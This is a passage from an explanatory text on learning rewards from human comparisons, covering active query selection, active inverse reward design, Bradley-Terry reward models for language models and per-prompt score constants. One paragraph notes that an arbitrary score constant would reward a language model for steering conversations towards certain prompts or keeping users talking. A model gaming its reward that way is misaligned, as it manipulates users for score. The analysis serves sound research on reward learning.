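Errors in the estimate matter more in tasks that can end. If the estimated rewards along some loop add up to slightly more than zero, an agent that maximises them without discounting will go round the loop for ever. If every loop adds up to less than zero, the agent will hurry to finish, whether or not it should. In 1,080 runs on small grids, Knox and colleagues compared this agent with one that picks the action with the highest estimate. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better.

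People may be able to judge in either way. Knox and colleagues suspected in 2022 that training or interface design could influence which way they judge, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up that idea. Learning about the deposit would require people to judge only what they see in the clip.

### Choosing the next comparison

The number of possible pairs of clips is usually enormous, so the learner needs a rule for choosing among them. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed an early one in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). They wanted to learn how people would like a car to drive, which is hard for people to demonstrate or score with numbers. Their method constructs pairs of driving trajectories and, like Amin and Singh's greedy rule for environments, picks the pair whose answer should remove the most volume. In simulated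 driving, it converged faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct new ones.

With noisy answers, no candidate is ever strictly ruled out. The learner multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of the answer under that candidate, and counts the total weight lost as the volume removed. If $p(q)$ is the probability that the learner assigns to answer $q$, the expected loss is

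$$1-\sum_q p(q)^2.$$

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, point out a flaw in this rule. The score is highest when all answers are equally likely, and the learner can guarantee that by showing the same clip twice. The answer halves the weight of every candidate and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the rule works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck before it finds such a question.

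Even when the two clips differ, the rule favours pairs that people can hardly tell apart. If a household robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely, it would ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead, which they write as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$H(q)-\mathbb E_{R}\,H(q\mid R).$$

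The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the person's uncertainty, averaged over the candidate rewards. The best question is one whose answer the learner can't predict but the person can easily give.

In the two-state example, volume removal and information gain favour different queries. Suppose the flat and deposit rewards are equally likely. Under volume removal, comparing "stay" with "switch" at A scores 0.375 and comparing two identical clips scores 0.5, so the learner asks the useless question about identical clips. Information gain is 0.31 bits for the first comparison and zero for the second.

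Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four simulated robotics tasks, each run with 100 random rewards. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both rules on people, 15 in a driving and a tossing simulation and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in every task, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) found the same advantage in a longer set of experiments, where information gain reduced wrong answers most in the early questions.

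The learner can use the same score to decide when to stop. If each question carries a penalty, the learner subtracts it from the expected information and should stop once even the best question scores below zero. A learner that also has demonstrations should use them first, according to *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), presumably because it can then ask about what they left uncertain.

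These selection rules reduce the number of questions the learner needs to ask, but they can't separate rewards that the available clips can't separate. If the learner could only show endless runs from A, every rule would fail to separate the flat and deposit rewards. If one-step clips are available, even picking clips at random would find a pair that separates them soon enough.

### Asking designers to choose between reward functions

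Designers often write reward functions by trial and error, and stop when the system behaves well. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a learner should treat the final reward function only as evidence about what the designer wants. In their method, *inverse reward design*, the learner assumes that this function leads to good behaviour in the environment where the designer tested it, and infers the true reward from that.

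Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) give an example of what this misses in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. A designer wants a program to buy cheap flights, but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. After the designer penalises price and stopovers, the program picks the right flight from the test list, so the designer stops there and forgets to penalise overnight flights. The program then buys an overnight flight from the next list.

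The designer's final reward reveals only which flight is best, just as an optimal agent reveals only its best action. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask the designer to choose between a few reward functions at a time, including ones that lead to poor choices. In the example, one option would make the program buy a 6-dollar overnight flight and the other an 8-dollar daytime flight. Neither flight is the best on the list, but by choosing the second, the designer shows a dislike of flying overnight.

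A designer who never makes mistakes can give five possible answers when asked to pick the best of five reward functions. Asking the designer to compare them in pairs can reveal their complete order, and there are up to 120 possible orders. In the corridor z–y–x, the learner could ask the designer to choose between a reward function that makes the agent settle at y and one that makes it settle at z. The choice shows whether $R(y)$ is positive without building a wall.

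The learner chooses each set of options by information gain. It assumes that the designer picks reward function $w$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\beta\;\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_w}\left[G_{R^*}(\tau)\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_w$ is the behaviour that $w$ leads to, $G_{R^*}$ is the return under the true reward, and $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. In another version, the designer sets the weights of one to three features while the learner fixes the rest.

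Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10-by-10 grid with 20 hot and cold objects. They used simulated designers, up to a million candidate rewards, 20 questions per run and 100 new environments to measure the loss. Asking about small sets of options did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the learner picked the sets at random. When the learner chose the sets actively, the loss fell substantially further.

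The method could also learn a reward with interactions between features even when its queries included only rewards without them. When the learner's model wrongly excluded interactions, the learner became confident but still did badly in the new environments, as expected of a misspecified model.

The method helps because it asks about inferior behaviour, which provides information that *optimal* behaviour doesn't. It doesn't help with the deposit if runs are endless and start at A. It also can't determine the weight of a feature that never occurs in the test environment, though Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing environments to deal with that. Their study had no human participants, so we don't yet know how reliably real designers would answer.

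### Scores for the answers of language models

The largest use of comparisons today is in training language models. People see a prompt $x$ and two answers, and say which is better. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to give each answer a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers with high scores. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is the noisy judge again:

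$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\right)}.$$

Both answers belong to the same prompt, so adding any number $c(x)$ to all the scores for that prompt does not change any probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. For two answers to a medical question, scores of 9 and 10 give the same probabilities as scores of $-10$ and $-9$, so the comparison shows which answer is better but not whether either is safe to follow.

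Each prompt thus has one free constant, as each state does for a softmax agent that makes a single decision. *Poolwise* (2026) shows that differences between prompts could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the variation in scores, without any change in how well the model fits the comparisons.

The constant is harmless when someone uses the scores only to choose among answers to one prompt, but it matters if they apply the same cut-off to all prompts or add up scores over a conversation. The model's answer influences what the user writes next, so an arbitrary bonus for some prompts rewards the model for steering the conversation towards them, and a bonus for every prompt rewards it for keeping the user talking.

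Knox and colleagues (2023) offer a solution to the second problem. If people judge an answer by regret, taking into account where the conversation is likely to go, the score already accounts for later turns. The model should then pick the answer with the highest score at each turn rather than add up scores across turns. Developers were already doing something close to this, although they described the scores as rewards and had no clear reason for ignoring later turns.

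A learner that does need the constants has to ask a different kind of question. One option is to ask for numerical ratings. *Poolwise* points out that a model trained on ratings is penalised for a wrong constant, which pulls its average score for each prompt towards the average rating. This helps only if people use the rating scale in the same way for different prompts. Another option would be to ask for comparisons between answers to different prompts. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the scores of two items are comparable only if a chain of comparisons connects them or, for a network that generalises, if they resemble items compared in its training data.

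### Fewer comparisons for the same result

Recent work on choosing comparisons for language models aims to reduce the number of labels needed. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for choosing which answers people or other judges should compare. Two of the rules are new and favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. The data collected gave results as good as or better than those of fixed selection methods, with as little as a sixth of the labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) adds a bound on the number of labels, which depends on how hard the problem is. It also reports consistent improvements over earlier rules, both in the accuracy of the reward model and in picking the best of several answers.

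The savings don't appear everywhere. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) concludes that choosing comparisons at random is hard to improve on when the language model is trained on them directly, without a separate reward model. One possible reason is that the selection rules depend on a good estimate of what the learner doesn't know. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that these rules often rely on local approximations to the reward model, and that nobody has fully studied how good the approximations are for deep networks.

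Better selection can't determine the constants $c(x)$ as long as both answers in every question belong to the same prompt.

Pairwise comparisons can also miss how people's preferences differ. Suppose half of the people rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b. But b is everyone's second choice in the first case, and a is in the second. Anonymous pairwise comparisons therefore can't identify the natural compromise, however many are collected, whereas asking each person to rank all three answers would. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites the general result that learning how preferences vary across people requires rankings of at least three answers.
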